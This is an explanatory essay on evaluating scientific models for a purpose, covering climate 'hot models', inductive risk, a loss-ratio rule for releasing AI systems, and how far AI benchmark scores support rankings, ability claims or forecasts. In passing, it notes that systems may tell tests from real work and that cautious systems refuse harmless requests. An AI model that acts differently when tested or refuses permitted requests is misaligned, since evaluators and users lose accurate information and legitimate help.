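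For some purposes, a direct test of a model is unacceptable or impossible. It would be unacceptable to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to find out whether a simulation correctly predicts where the radioactive material will go. Climate scientists project the effects of several levels of future emissions, but at most one of those levels will occur, so they can't test every projection directly.

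Evaluators then have to rely on indirect tests, which run the model under other conditions. For the reactor, they might check how well the simulation reproduces the spread of other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results give only weak support. The evaluators need tests in hilly places, or an argument from physics that the hills will not make the predictions inaccurate. Parker offers no general rule for how far a result in one context applies to another, and says that this is sometimes very hard to judge.

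Most real evaluations combine several kinds of evidence. For the Rhine delta, the researchers simulated past years and checked whether the model correctly showed when certain lakes had risen past the level at which serious damage begins. They also altered the dikes in the model and checked that flood damage fell by a plausible amount. They concluded that the model was adequate because it passed a series of such checks, but Parker notes that they did not explain why passing them was enough. She leaves open how evaluators should combine their evidence, and suggests that theories of statistical evidence might help.

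### Errors that cancel

Tests of components are hard to interpret because an error in one part of a model can compensate for an error in another, as the extra depth and the copper strips did in the San Francisco Bay model. Suppose a storm-surge model makes the effect of the wind 30 cm too large and the effect of low air pressure 30 cm too small. An evaluator who allows errors of up to 10 cm would reject both parts, although the total is exactly right. If programmers then correct only the wind, the forecast becomes 30 cm too low, and the model gives worse warnings than it did before the correction.

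Parker concludes that evaluators can collect facts about a model's accuracy one feature at a time, but often cannot judge its adequacy that way. Whether an error matters can depend on the rest of the model, and even on what users do with the output. Weather forecasters, for example, correct their models' results for known biases. To know what a component test should show, evaluators need a hypothesis about how the model succeeds. If the surge model works because every part is nearly right, a 30 cm error in the wind's contribution is evidence against it. If it works because its errors cancel, evaluators should expect such an error and an opposite one elsewhere.

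Errors that cancel in one context may not cancel in another. Suppose the surge model exaggerates the effect of wind by a fifth and always underestimates the effect of air pressure by 30 cm. When the wind raises the sea by 1.5 metres, the errors cancel. When it raises the sea by 3 metres, the wind error doubles to 60 cm and the forecast is 30 cm too high, which tests in moderate storms would not reveal.

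Parker allows a purpose to include a condition on how the model succeeds, for example that it predicts correctly for roughly the right reasons. People can use such a condition to rule out a model whose correct predictions depend on a coincidence, however good its record.

### The climate models that ran hot

Around 2020, climate scientists had to decide what to do with models that did well overall but badly on one important point. Modelling groups around the world run a shared set of experiments, the sixth round of which is called CMIP6. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had normally given every model's projection equal weight, a practice called "model democracy". There was no accepted way to measure how much better one model was than another, and the average of all the models often matched past observations better than any single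 model did. Equal weighting also meant the IPCC didn't have to call any country's model inferior.

Many CMIP6 models projected much more warming than scientists expected. Climate sensitivity is the long-term rise in global temperature if carbon dioxide in the air doubled, and for decades scientists had thought it was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), 18% of the CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 5°C. Yet, as Parker explains in her 2024 book, these "hot models" had performed well on the usual tests against past climate, and scientists considered them an improvement on earlier ones.

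She traces the dilemma to what she calls the mirror view, which is much the same as the perfect-model ideal. An average can hide poor results on one variable or during part of the period it covers.

Some researchers therefore tested how the models' temperatures respond to greenhouse gases specifically. One test compared simulated and observed warming between 1981 and 2017, when greenhouse gas levels changed significantly but other influences on the climate did not. Many of the hot models did badly. To project global temperature, the IPCC averaged the results of three studies that gave such models less weight or none, then averaged that with the result of a simpler model. Its projections for 2100 are 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain average of the CMIP6 models, depending on future emissions.

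The researchers compared the models with recorded temperatures, so a model that projected high warming could have passed. This partly answers the suspicion that they looked for faults only in results they disliked, since they ran the tests because they found the projections implausible. The tests were indirect because they used past warming to judge projections of future warming, but there is a physical reason to carry the result over, since the response to greenhouse gases drives both.

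The IPCC kept equal weights for most other variables. Parker's *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) presents this difference as an example of judging models by their adequacy for a purpose. The IPCC's explanation only partly supports her. The IPCC said that robust methods for adjusting the projections did not yet exist for variables other than surface temperature, ocean warming and sea level. The hot models kept their full weight for these other variables because scientists had not agreed on how to judge them, not because the models had passed separate tests.

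There are better reasons to think that the hot models remain useful for some purposes. Models disagree widely about the future risk of drought in the North American southwest, but Carbon Brief reports that the disagreement has little to do with their climate sensitivity. Researchers can also study the effects of 2°C of warming by taking each model's results from the years in which it reaches that level. A hot model reaches it too early, but its other results at that point may still be informative. The climate science blog RealClimate (2021) notes that the IPCC kept the hot models in its maps for fixed levels of warming to avoid losing this information.

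This method does not show when the world will reach 2°C, and for some variables the speed of warming matters. Many studies also need projections for particular dates. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, warn that researchers without guidance may average all the models and so overestimate the warming. They suggest using only models whose response to rising carbon dioxide falls within the IPCC's likely range. Those models give temperature projections close to the IPCC's, but this approach excludes about 40% of the models, along with anything they get right about regional climates. Researchers who study unlikely but very damaging outcomes may want to keep the hot models, since a sensitivity above 5°C remains possible.

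### When nobody can show that a model is adequate

The philosopher Joel Katzav argued in 2014 that assessments of climate models should not aim to establish adequacy for a purpose. Evaluators often cannot tell whether a climate model will predict long-term changes within a stated margin of error. He proposed that they ask instead whether its results are "real possibilities", meaning roughly that we have no good reason to think they could not happen.

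Parker replies that showing real possibilities is itself a purpose. If evaluators cannot tell whether a model predicts the sea level in 2100 to within 10 cm, they can still ask whether it is adequate for showing a rise that might happen. They may sometimes be unable to establish even that, but she regards this as an unfortunate limit on what we know and not a fault in the standard.

Her reply defends the definition well, but the easier purpose may not be the one people need. Engineers planning a sea wall can use the fact that a one-metre rise is possible, but to choose the wall's height they also want to know how likely that rise is. The easier purpose also needs its own evidence, because a model with false assumptions does not automatically show what could happen. *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* (Dethier, 2023) challenges the idea that possibilities should replace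 probabilities in climate science, while *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (Katzav, 2025) defends it.

Evaluators can legitimately move to an easier purpose if they say openly that they have changed it and nobody goes on using the model for the harder one. This can look like the excuse of the forecaster who predicted drizzle before a flood, but the forecaster changed the purpose only after people had relied on the forecast.

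### Users' mistakes and the value of accuracy

Another objection is that Parker's view unfairly counts a model as inadequate when the problem lies with its users or their methods. For example, a model might represent its target almost perfectly, but its users cannot understand it, or their method introduces errors into the results. Parker answers that the model is inadequate only for that purpose and in that context, and would no doubt be adequate in many others. Scientists often have to work with imperfect methods and want to know whether they will succeed with them. If the model is inadequate, they don't have to change it, since it may be better to improve the method.

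This seems right, but it means that a verdict of "inadequate" is not very helpful on its own. Evaluators should also say, if they can, whether the problem is with the model, the users, the method or the circumstances.

Parker also considers the complaint that her view is too narrow, because scientists sometimes want an accurate representation for its own sake. She sees no reason accurate representation can't be a purpose too. Evaluators may study a model's accuracy first and decide later what the model is good for. This makes her view more general but less distinctive, since a supporter of the perfect-model ideal could now restate that ideal as one purpose among others.

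The last objection is that the view hides the importance of accuracy by treating computing time and ease of use as equally important. The critic says that as computers improve, practical limits will disappear and highly accurate models will serve a broad range of purposes. Parker agrees that accurate models are desirable for many purposes even today. But faster computers will not remove the limits of human understanding, and scientists have to choose models for the work they are doing now. She claims that practical features are as important as accuracy only in the sense that a model that is too slow or too hard to use can stop scientists from reaching their goal, just as an inaccurate one can.

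Ease of use still cannot replace accuracy when a model is applied to new conditions. Forecasters with a long record of successful predictions from a storm-surge model can rely on it without knowing exactly why it works. But they compiled that record in a climate like today's, so someone planning for a much warmer climate needs another reason to expect the model to work. The best reason would be that it represents the wind, the water and the coast accurately enough to work in that climate too.

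## Whether the cost of error should set the standard

If a model has to succeed more reliably when its purpose is more important, as Parker allows, someone has to judge how bad a failure would be, and it isn't obvious that the scientist should be the one to do it. According to the "value-free ideal", moral and political values may influence which questions scientists study and what people do with the answers, but not whether scientists accept a claim. The best-known objection is the argument from inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence.

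### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, first set aside some arguments that he thought too weak. It takes a value judgment to have science at all, or to study one problem instead of another, but a defender of the ideal can reply that these judgments come before the science. Scientists also have personal preferences, but they can try to keep them out of their work. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would have to make value judgments. His argument goes like this:

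1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be.

Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of doing science. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Most people would want much stronger evidence about the drug. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

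Statistical methods still require this judgment, because anyone who uses them to test a hypothesis has to choose a significance level. Rudner quoted a textbook that listed the usual levels of 5%, 1% and 0.3% and added that there was "nothing sacred" about them.

### Jeffrey's vaccine

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, but denied that accepting hypotheses is a scientist's job.

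Jeffrey imagined that tests on a sample gave a certain probability that a batch of polio vaccine was free from active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, so a scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all will fail either the doctor or the vet. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then have to reject a vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. The problem is worse for a law of nature, which people rely on in so many ways that nobody could estimate the harm from a mistake. He concluded that scientists should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet decide for themselves.

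Rudner had already answered this suggestion in 1953. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability is 98% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 98%, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal. Another difficulty was that real science looks nothing like his description of it, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

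Jeffrey's reply works for private beliefs, because someone can be 98% confident that the vaccine is clean without first accepting a statement about their own confidence. But to publish the figure, the laboratory has to decide that it has checked its instruments and calculations enough for other people to rely on them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but uses the difference between private and public decisions to complete Rudner's answer.

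Steele also generalises Rudner's assumption about the form in which scientists report results. The form can matter a great deal. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 30% chance of a flood, but the official warning system allows only "low" or "high". Either word will mislead someone, and a sensible adviser would choose between them by asking which mistake would do more harm.

### Choices made before there is a result

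In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Her main example was animal studies on whether dioxins, which are toxic by-products of some industrial processes, cause cancer. The researchers had to choose a significance level, decide which marks on a microscope slide were tumours, and choose a way to estimate the effect of low doses from that of high ones. They could be wrong about any of these, and their choices affected the results that regulators saw. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about how many showed cancer.

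Choosing a significance level means trading one kind of mistake for another, as an invented experiment shows. Suppose 10% of rats normally develop a certain tumour, and researchers expose 50 rats to a chemical to see whether it raises the rate. If they call the chemical harmful only when at least 10 rats develop the tumour, they have a 2.5% chance of calling a harmless chemical harmful and a 44% chance of missing a chemical that doubles the rate. If they require only 7 rats with tumours, the chance of a miss falls to 10%, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 23%. False alarms lead to needless regulation, and misses leave people exposed to a harmful chemical. The researchers could reduce both risks by using more rats, but they would still have to decide how many were worth the money and the delay.

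People who evaluate AI systems make similar choices when they decide whether a vague or incomplete answer counts as harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that counting borderline answers as harmful raises the measured rate of harm for the same system.

Douglas thinks that values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but can never be evidence themselves. A manufacturer's wish that a chemical were safe is no reason to count fewer tumours. This distinction can be hard to see in practice. A pathologist who calls every doubtful mark a tumour may be reasonably cautious, but anyone who reads only the total will think the evidence against the chemical is stronger than it is. The pathologist should at least report how many marks were doubtful.

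### Betz's defence of hedged claims

The philosopher Gregor Betz favours solutions like reporting the doubtful cases separately. In 2013 he defended the value-free ideal by arguing that scientists can weaken their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. They can give a range instead of a single figure, say that an outcome is possible instead of likely, or state which assumptions a result depends on. His reasons are partly democratic. He thinks that citizens and their representatives should decide which risks to take, and that experts who build their own values into their findings make part of that decision for them.

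Hedging works well for the experiment with 50 rats. The researchers can report that 8 rats developed tumours, explain how often each threshold would lead to each kind of mistake, and let the regulator choose the threshold. They can also publish each pathologist's count.

Reporting a range works less well when a result depends on many choices. Ten choices with two defensible options each give 1,024 versions of the result, and a range that covers them all may be too wide to use. Someone also has to decide which options are defensible and which doubts are reasonable. Critics see the same inductive risk in those decisions, because a doubt that seems fussy when testing belt buckles may be reasonable when testing a drug.

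Betz can correctly reply that some claims are so secure that nobody would ask for more evidence however high the stakes, but these may not be the claims people need. If evaluators can say beyond reasonable doubt only that an AI system fails in between 0 and 20% of cases, they have told the developer very little about whether to release it. Hedging seems right when the hedged claim is still useful. When it isn't, evaluators have to make a bolder claim, and they should consider what will happen if they are wrong.

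### Putting the values into the purpose

In 2022 the philosophers Greg Lusk and Kevin Elliott used Parker's idea of adequacy for a purpose to say where values may enter. They call the claim that a batch of buckles is not defective a "plain" hypothesis, because it is stated without a purpose. They suggest that scientists instead ask whether the plain hypothesis is adequate for a purpose such as making trouser belts or car seat belts.

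On Rudner's account, a scientist with one set of test results might accept that the buckles are sound when thinking about trousers and reject the same hypothesis when thinking about car crashes. This is confusing, though not quite a contradiction. Lusk and Elliott would say that the scientist accepts a hypothesis about trousers and rejects a different one about cars. Their proposal also deals with Jeffrey's complaint that the hypothesis about the vaccine doesn't show what the vaccine is for.

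People's values affect which purpose they choose and what they count as achieving it, including how likely success has to be. Some of the conditions for achieving it may have nothing to do with accuracy. Lusk and Elliott discuss a fast method for assessing toxic chemicals that California tried. It made slightly more mistakes than the standard method, but the standard method was so slow that many toxic chemicals stayed on the market while they waited for assessment. Suppose a slow method examines 20 toxic chemicals a year and identifies 95% of them, while a fast method examines 200 and identifies 90%. The slow method identifies 19 toxic chemicals a year and the fast one identifies 180.

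Elliott and Daniel McKaughan had earlier described the California case as one in which practical values took priority over accuracy. Elliott and Lusk now say that neither has to override the other. The purpose determines how accurate and how fast a method has to be.

Lusk and Elliott hope this could lead to a partial truce. Defenders of the value-free ideal could say that scientists assess only whether a method is adequate, and their opponents could say that values helped determine what "adequate" meant. Lusk and Elliott expect some opponents to refuse, and those opponents have a good reason. Whether a method is adequate is itself uncertain, so somebody still has to decide how much evidence of its adequacy to require. Parker accepts this in *Model Evaluation*, where she recommends a more careful assessment if a wrong verdict about a model's adequacy could do significant harm. The stakes can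 therefore affect both how often a model has to succeed and how sure its evaluators have to be that it will.

### Purposes that excuse a poor model

If a purpose can include anything people value, they may be able to choose one for which a bad model counts as adequate. Suppose a developer decides that the purpose of a safety test is to let a product launch on schedule. A quick test that every system passes would reliably achieve this, so it is adequate for that purpose on Parker's definition. Douglas's rule does not exclude the test either, because nobody has lied or treated a wish as evidence.

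The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more useful requirement, which is that a study claiming to test a hypothesis should be likely to give a negative result if the hypothesis is false. The developer's test fails this requirement as a test of safety, because an unsafe system would pass it too.

It also helps if people have to state the purpose next to the result, because a result described as "adequate for keeping to the launch schedule" would not reassure readers. They should also state the purpose in advance. Kaur recommends that, before deciding on deployment, developers register the kinds of harm they will test for, the rates they aim to detect and their criteria for the decision.

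These precautions make it harder to pass off a poor test as a good one, but they don't make the purpose itself good. A company could test rigorously for the failures that would cost it money, report the results honestly, and still ignore the failures that would hurt other people. The objection would be moral, and testing the same failures more accurately would not resolve it.

### What the stakes can change

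People often say that a more dangerous use needs "a higher standard". This can mean that different features matter, that the allowed error is smaller, or that more confidence is required. Distinguishing these meanings is useful because a test may meet one requirement and not another.

The company's letter-sorting system made 10 mistakes in a trial of 500 letters, an error rate of 2% against a limit of 5%. Suppose a hospital wants to use the same system to sort referrals, and its letters are similar enough for the trial to apply.

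The hospital may care about different features. If 20 of the letters in the trial were urgent and the system misfiled 2 of them, its overall error rate is still 2%, but its error rate for urgent letters is 10%. The company had no reason to count the urgent letters separately. Brigandt argues in *Social values influence the adequacy conditions of scientific theories* that the influence of social values goes beyond inductive risk to the conditions a theory has to meet to be adequate. The hospital's separate limit on errors in urgent letters would be such a condition for a test.

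The hospital may also want a lower limit, such as 3%, which reduces the tolerance for underestimating the error rate from 3 percentage points to 1. Or it may keep the 5% limit but want to be 99% confident instead of 95%.

The trial of 500 letters easily meets the demand for 99% confidence in the 5% limit. It does not show that the system is within a 3% limit, even with 95% confidence, because a system that misfiles exactly 3% of letters would make 10 or fewer mistakes in 500 about 11% of the time. It also provides very little evidence about urgent letters, since it included only 20. Nobody can tell whether the trial is good enough until the hospital says which kind of higher standard it wants.

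The stakes do not change how accurate the trial's estimate is. If the true error rate is 2.5%, the estimate is half a percentage point too low for both the company and the hospital. The prospect of terrible consequences is a good reason to check a forecast again, but it is not evidence that the forecast is wrong.

### The acceptance rule

A decision-maker can work out the required confidence from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Jeffrey's example is someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. She thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If falling in would be as bad as missing the skating, she should skate. If it would be ten times as bad, she should stay on the shore, even though the ice is just as likely to hold.

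The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI system. Let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe, given all the evidence. Let *C*ₐ be the cost of accepting an unsafe system and *C*ᵣ the cost of rejecting a safe one, both compared with making the right decision. The expected cost of accepting the system is *pC*ₐ, and the expected cost of rejecting it is (1 − *p*)*C*ᵣ. Accepting is the better choice, or at least as good, when

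$$pC_a\le(1-p)C_r$$

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*C*ₐ gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\le\frac{C_r}{C_a}=\frac{1}{L}$$

The rule, which Kaur also derives, is to accept a system only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/*L*. Here *L* is the loss ratio, the loss from wrongly accepting an unsafe system divided by the loss from wrongly rejecting a safe one.

| Loss ratio | Highest acceptable odds that the system is unsafe | Highest acceptable probability |
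|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 to 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1 to 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

With a loss ratio of 100, the probability that the system is unsafe must be about 1% or less. This does not mean that the system may fail in 1% of its uses. It also isn't the same as passing a test at the 99% confidence level, because the probability depends on both the test result and what people had reason to believe beforehand.

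Suppose the loss ratio is 100 and, before the test, the system is as likely to be unsafe as safe. A clean result is then good enough only if an unsafe system would produce it at most a hundredth as often as a safe one. If the odds that the system was unsafe were only 1 to 9 before the test, about one-eleventh as often would be enough. The number of trials this takes depends mainly on how rare the harm is. Two people who agree about the test and the losses can still disagree about the release if they started with different odds.

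Some statisticians think there is often no good basis for any starting odds. Jeffrey discussed an alternative by the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed choosing the procedure whose worst expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey thought this extremely pessimistic as a general rule. He accepted that people should sometimes be as cautious as possible, but knew of no account of when. If evaluators considered only the worst case after a test and ignored how likely it was, then whenever the loss ratio was above 1 they would reject every system that was not certain to be safe, however much they had tested it.

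The loss ratio is also open to dispute. Rejecting a safe system causes losses too, and they may be large if the system would help doctors save lives. A company that loses income from a delay will probably put the ratio lower than the people whom a failure would injure. The rule doesn't determine whose losses to count, but it does show what ratio a decision implies. A developer who releases a system with a 5% chance of being unsafe is acting as if the loss ratio were at most 19, and other people can ask whether that is reasonable. The developer may have better options than accepting or rejecting the system, such as running more tests or releasing it to a small group first.

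### How far the forecast is from the limit

To use the rule, people also have to define "unsafe", often by setting a limit on the rate of failure. Suppose evaluators forecast 2 serious failures per 100,000 uses of a system. If the limit is 10, the true rate could be 5 times the forecast without exceeding the limit, but if the limit is 3, it could be only 1.5 times the forecast.

Now suppose that the true rate is 4, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2. This error makes no difference if the limit is 10, because the system is safe enough either way, but it leads people to release an unsafe system if the limit is 3.

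Suppose the evaluators also know how their past forecasts turned out, and that this forecast is no different from the rest. The true rate was more than 1.5 times the forecast in 20% of past cases, and more than 5 times in 0.5%. With a limit of 10, the probability that the system is unsafe is 0.5%, which is low enough for any loss ratio up to 199. With a limit of 3, the probability is 20%, which is low enough only for a loss ratio of 4 or less. At a loss ratio of 100, the same forecast is therefore good enough for the limit of 10 but far from good enough for the limit of 3.

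The tolerance therefore depends on the distance between the forecast and the limit as well as on the stakes. High stakes may lead people to set a lower limit, but they don't always require a very exact test. If the forecast were 0.1 failures per 100,000 uses and the limit were 3, the true rate could be 30 times the forecast without exceeding the limit, so even a crude test might be enough. If the forecast were 2.9, almost any underestimate would matter. If the forecast were 20 and the limit were 10, the concern would be an overestimate, but rejecting the system would be a mistake only if the true rate were half the forecast or less.

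Evaluators can't say how precise a test has to be until they have a rough idea of the result. It makes sense to start with a quick, rough test and run a more exact one only if the forecast is close to the limit, as long as nobody changes the limit between the two tests.

A drawback of a single limit is that it ignores how far a system exceeds it. With a limit of 3 failures per 100,000 uses, a system with 3.1 and a system with 300 both count as unsafe, although the second does nearly a hundred times as much harm if every failure is equally bad. If the tests leave a real chance of the higher rate, evaluators should calculate the expected harm as well as the probability that the system exceeds the limit. The expected harm is the sum of the harm at each possible failure rate multiplied by the probability of that rate.

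## What a benchmark score can be taken to show

The rule for accepting a system requires a forecast of how often the system will fail in use, but benchmarks usually measure the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system completed. In early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was 80.9%. Someone could read that score as a ranking (the system is better than one that scored 75%), a measurement of an ability (it is good at software engineering) or a forecast (it will fix about four in five of the bugs a company gives it), and each reading needs different evidence.

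### Scores as rankings

A ranking only has to put systems in the right order. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends using benchmark scores for ranking in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks, including that developers tune their systems to them and that results often fail to carry over to the real world. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept the test questions secret. Instead they published them online and competed over them for years, and the field still made progress.

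Hardt's explanation is that rankings hold up even when absolute scores change. His main example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the original method and retested well-known systems on them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that the systems did about 11 to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept the same order. Other researchers built ImageNot, a dataset similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

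If two designs' scores are too high by the same amount, a researcher can still use them to choose which design to develop further. Hardt therefore regards rankings, not scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

Hardt is less confident about rankings of language models, because nobody outside the developer knows what text a model was trained on. A model trained on many questions similar to those in the test may outrank a better model that was not. He compares the models to students who prepared differently for an exam, and suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before the test.

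Another problem is that adding weak systems to a benchmark that combines many tasks can change which system ranks first. Suppose a benchmark averages the ranks of two systems over three tasks. System A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, so its average rank is 1.33 and system B's is 1.67. Now two more systems enter. Both do worse than B on every task, but both beat A on the third, where A drops to fourth place. A's average rank is now 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt says that this can happen on popular benchmarks, and that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

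Small differences may also be due to chance. If the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are a random sample of similar problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such scores is about 5 points, or somewhat less if the systems tend to fail on the same problems. A lead of one point is therefore weak evidence that the higher-scoring system is better.

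Even a correct ranking does not show whether the best system is good enough. In 2017, 160 research teams competed to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, using survey data from the Fragile Families study. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the best score for predicting material hardship was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A welfare office would have been unwise to rely on even the winner's predictions about individual families.

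### Scores as measurements of an ability

Developers often describe benchmarks as tests of abilities such as reasoning. This claim depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability or trait it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea because they cannot observe a trait like intelligence directly and have to infer it from answers to test questions.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of test validity. The psychologist Denny Borsboom has the strictest, which is that the trait being tested must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies what people conclude from a score and how they use it. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl defined a trait by its place in a "nomological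 network" of relations to other traits and to things people can observe. On their account, a test is valid to the extent that its scores show the relations the network predicts.

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for AI systems. Borsboom's account requires something inside the system that corresponds to reasoning, but researchers looking inside AI systems have mostly found mechanisms for much narrower things, such as addition. Messick's and Kane's accounts avoid this difficulty, but Freiesleben thinks they give too little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

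He recommends that researchers draw up the network before writing any test questions. A well-supported theory of human abilities, for example, treats reasoning as a combination of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers or drawing conclusions from premises. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. Researchers would test many AI systems on all of these and check whether the pattern appears. This is easier to do with AI systems than with people, who get tired of taking tests.

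If the pattern does not appear, the test may be bad or the theory may be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because benchmark design is still immature. But the theory describes human minds, and he accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in AI systems. Some studies suggest that systems can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. That gap could come from faulty tests, or it could be a real difference from people that we would miss by relying on a theory of human abilities.

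Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked existing benchmarks in this way in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 AI systems on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and compared the benchmarks' rankings of the systems. They dropped eight benchmarks whose scores barely separated the systems or depended too much on answer format.

Reasoning benchmarks ranked models similarly, but their rankings were about as similar to those of knowledge benchmarks, so the two labels may not refer to different abilities. Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently even when they shared a label such as "bias" or "refusal". The way a benchmark was scored also affected its rankings. In one analysis, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

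BBQ is a benchmark meant to measure bias, but its accuracy score ranked systems more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased system might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. A better score may therefore show only that a system reasons better, yet developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a system.

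These results do not prove that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts, so valid tests of different parts would disagree. The study also did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make reasoning and knowledge look more alike than they are. But benchmarks can pass a check like this. Tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of answering harmless ones ranked systems in nearly opposite orders, as expected if cautious systems tend to refuse both.

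### A review of 445 benchmarks

Most benchmark designers have not done this kind of work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They came from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search cut an initial 46,114 articles to 2,189, and a language model then screened out the clearly irrelevant ones. Its decisions agreed fairly well with those of human readers on a sample of 50. Twenty-nine experts checked the remaining 522, kept the 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

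| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence or argument that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The figure of 16% matters even for rankings, because without an estimate of uncertainty readers cannot tell whether a lead is real or due to chance. The many definitions helped less than one might expect, because nearly half were of concepts whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness.

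The choice of questions was another weakness. In 12.3% of cases, the designers relied entirely on data that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not show how well a system handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

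The review has limits. Usually one expert judged each article, and when two experts independently read 46 of them, they agreed only moderately. It covers conference papers, so it misses many benchmarks that companies build for themselves. A missing statistical test is a gap in the evidence, which someone else could fill by analysing the same results.

### Scores as forecasts

A company about to adopt a system wants to know how the system will behave once it is in use there. If the company relies on a benchmark score to find out, it is using the benchmark as a model of deployment, and whether this works depends on all five elements of Parker's standard.

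For SWE-bench Verified, the testers give a system the description of a real software bug and the code as it stood before programmers fixed it. The bugs come from 12 public projects in the programming language Python. The system writes a fix, and a set of automatic tests that it cannot see determines whether the fix works and whether it broke anything else. Suppose a company wants to use the score to predict how the system will do on its own code:

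| Parker's element | The company's use of SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Goal | To predict, within 5 percentage points, what share of bug reports the system will fix acceptably in the next three months |
| Target | The system's work on the company's own software |
| User | The manager who reads the score |
| Method | Run the system once on each of the 500 problems and use the share it solves as the forecast |
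| Circumstances | The problems and their solutions are public, and the company will use the same version of the system that the testers ran |

The "user" here is the manager, because she uses the benchmark as a model. The programmers who will work with the AI system are part of the target.

A benchmark tests the AI system itself, whereas the towing tank tests a model of the ship. Benchmarking is more like driving a real car around a test track that stands in for the roads. The benchmark models the system's surroundings, including its tasks, users, tools and oversight.

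SWE-bench Verified simplifies each of these. Its tasks are old bugs in well-known public projects, while the company's may be new bugs in private code and another programming language. The benchmark replaces users, who can answer questions or change their minds, with a written description. The tools depend on who runs the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its setup in February 2026. The only oversight is the automatic tests, whereas a senior programmer at the company might reject a fix that works but is hard to maintain, or spot a mistake and ask for another attempt.

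A benchmark tests the AI system itself, so nobody has to ask whether a small-scale copy behaves like the original. But this advantage disappears if the developer updates the system after the test, and it shrinks if the system can distinguish tests from real work.

The manager's forecast will probably fail. Chance alone could make it wrong by 3.5 points, which leaves little of her 5-point tolerance for all the differences between the benchmark and the company. She could improve the method without changing the benchmark. If earlier systems' fix rates had consistently been 30 points lower on the company's bugs than on the benchmark's, she could subtract 30 points from the new score. This would work as long as the gap stayed about the same. She could also test the system on a few hundred of the company's past bugs, which would be a direct test in Parker's sense and probably a better one.

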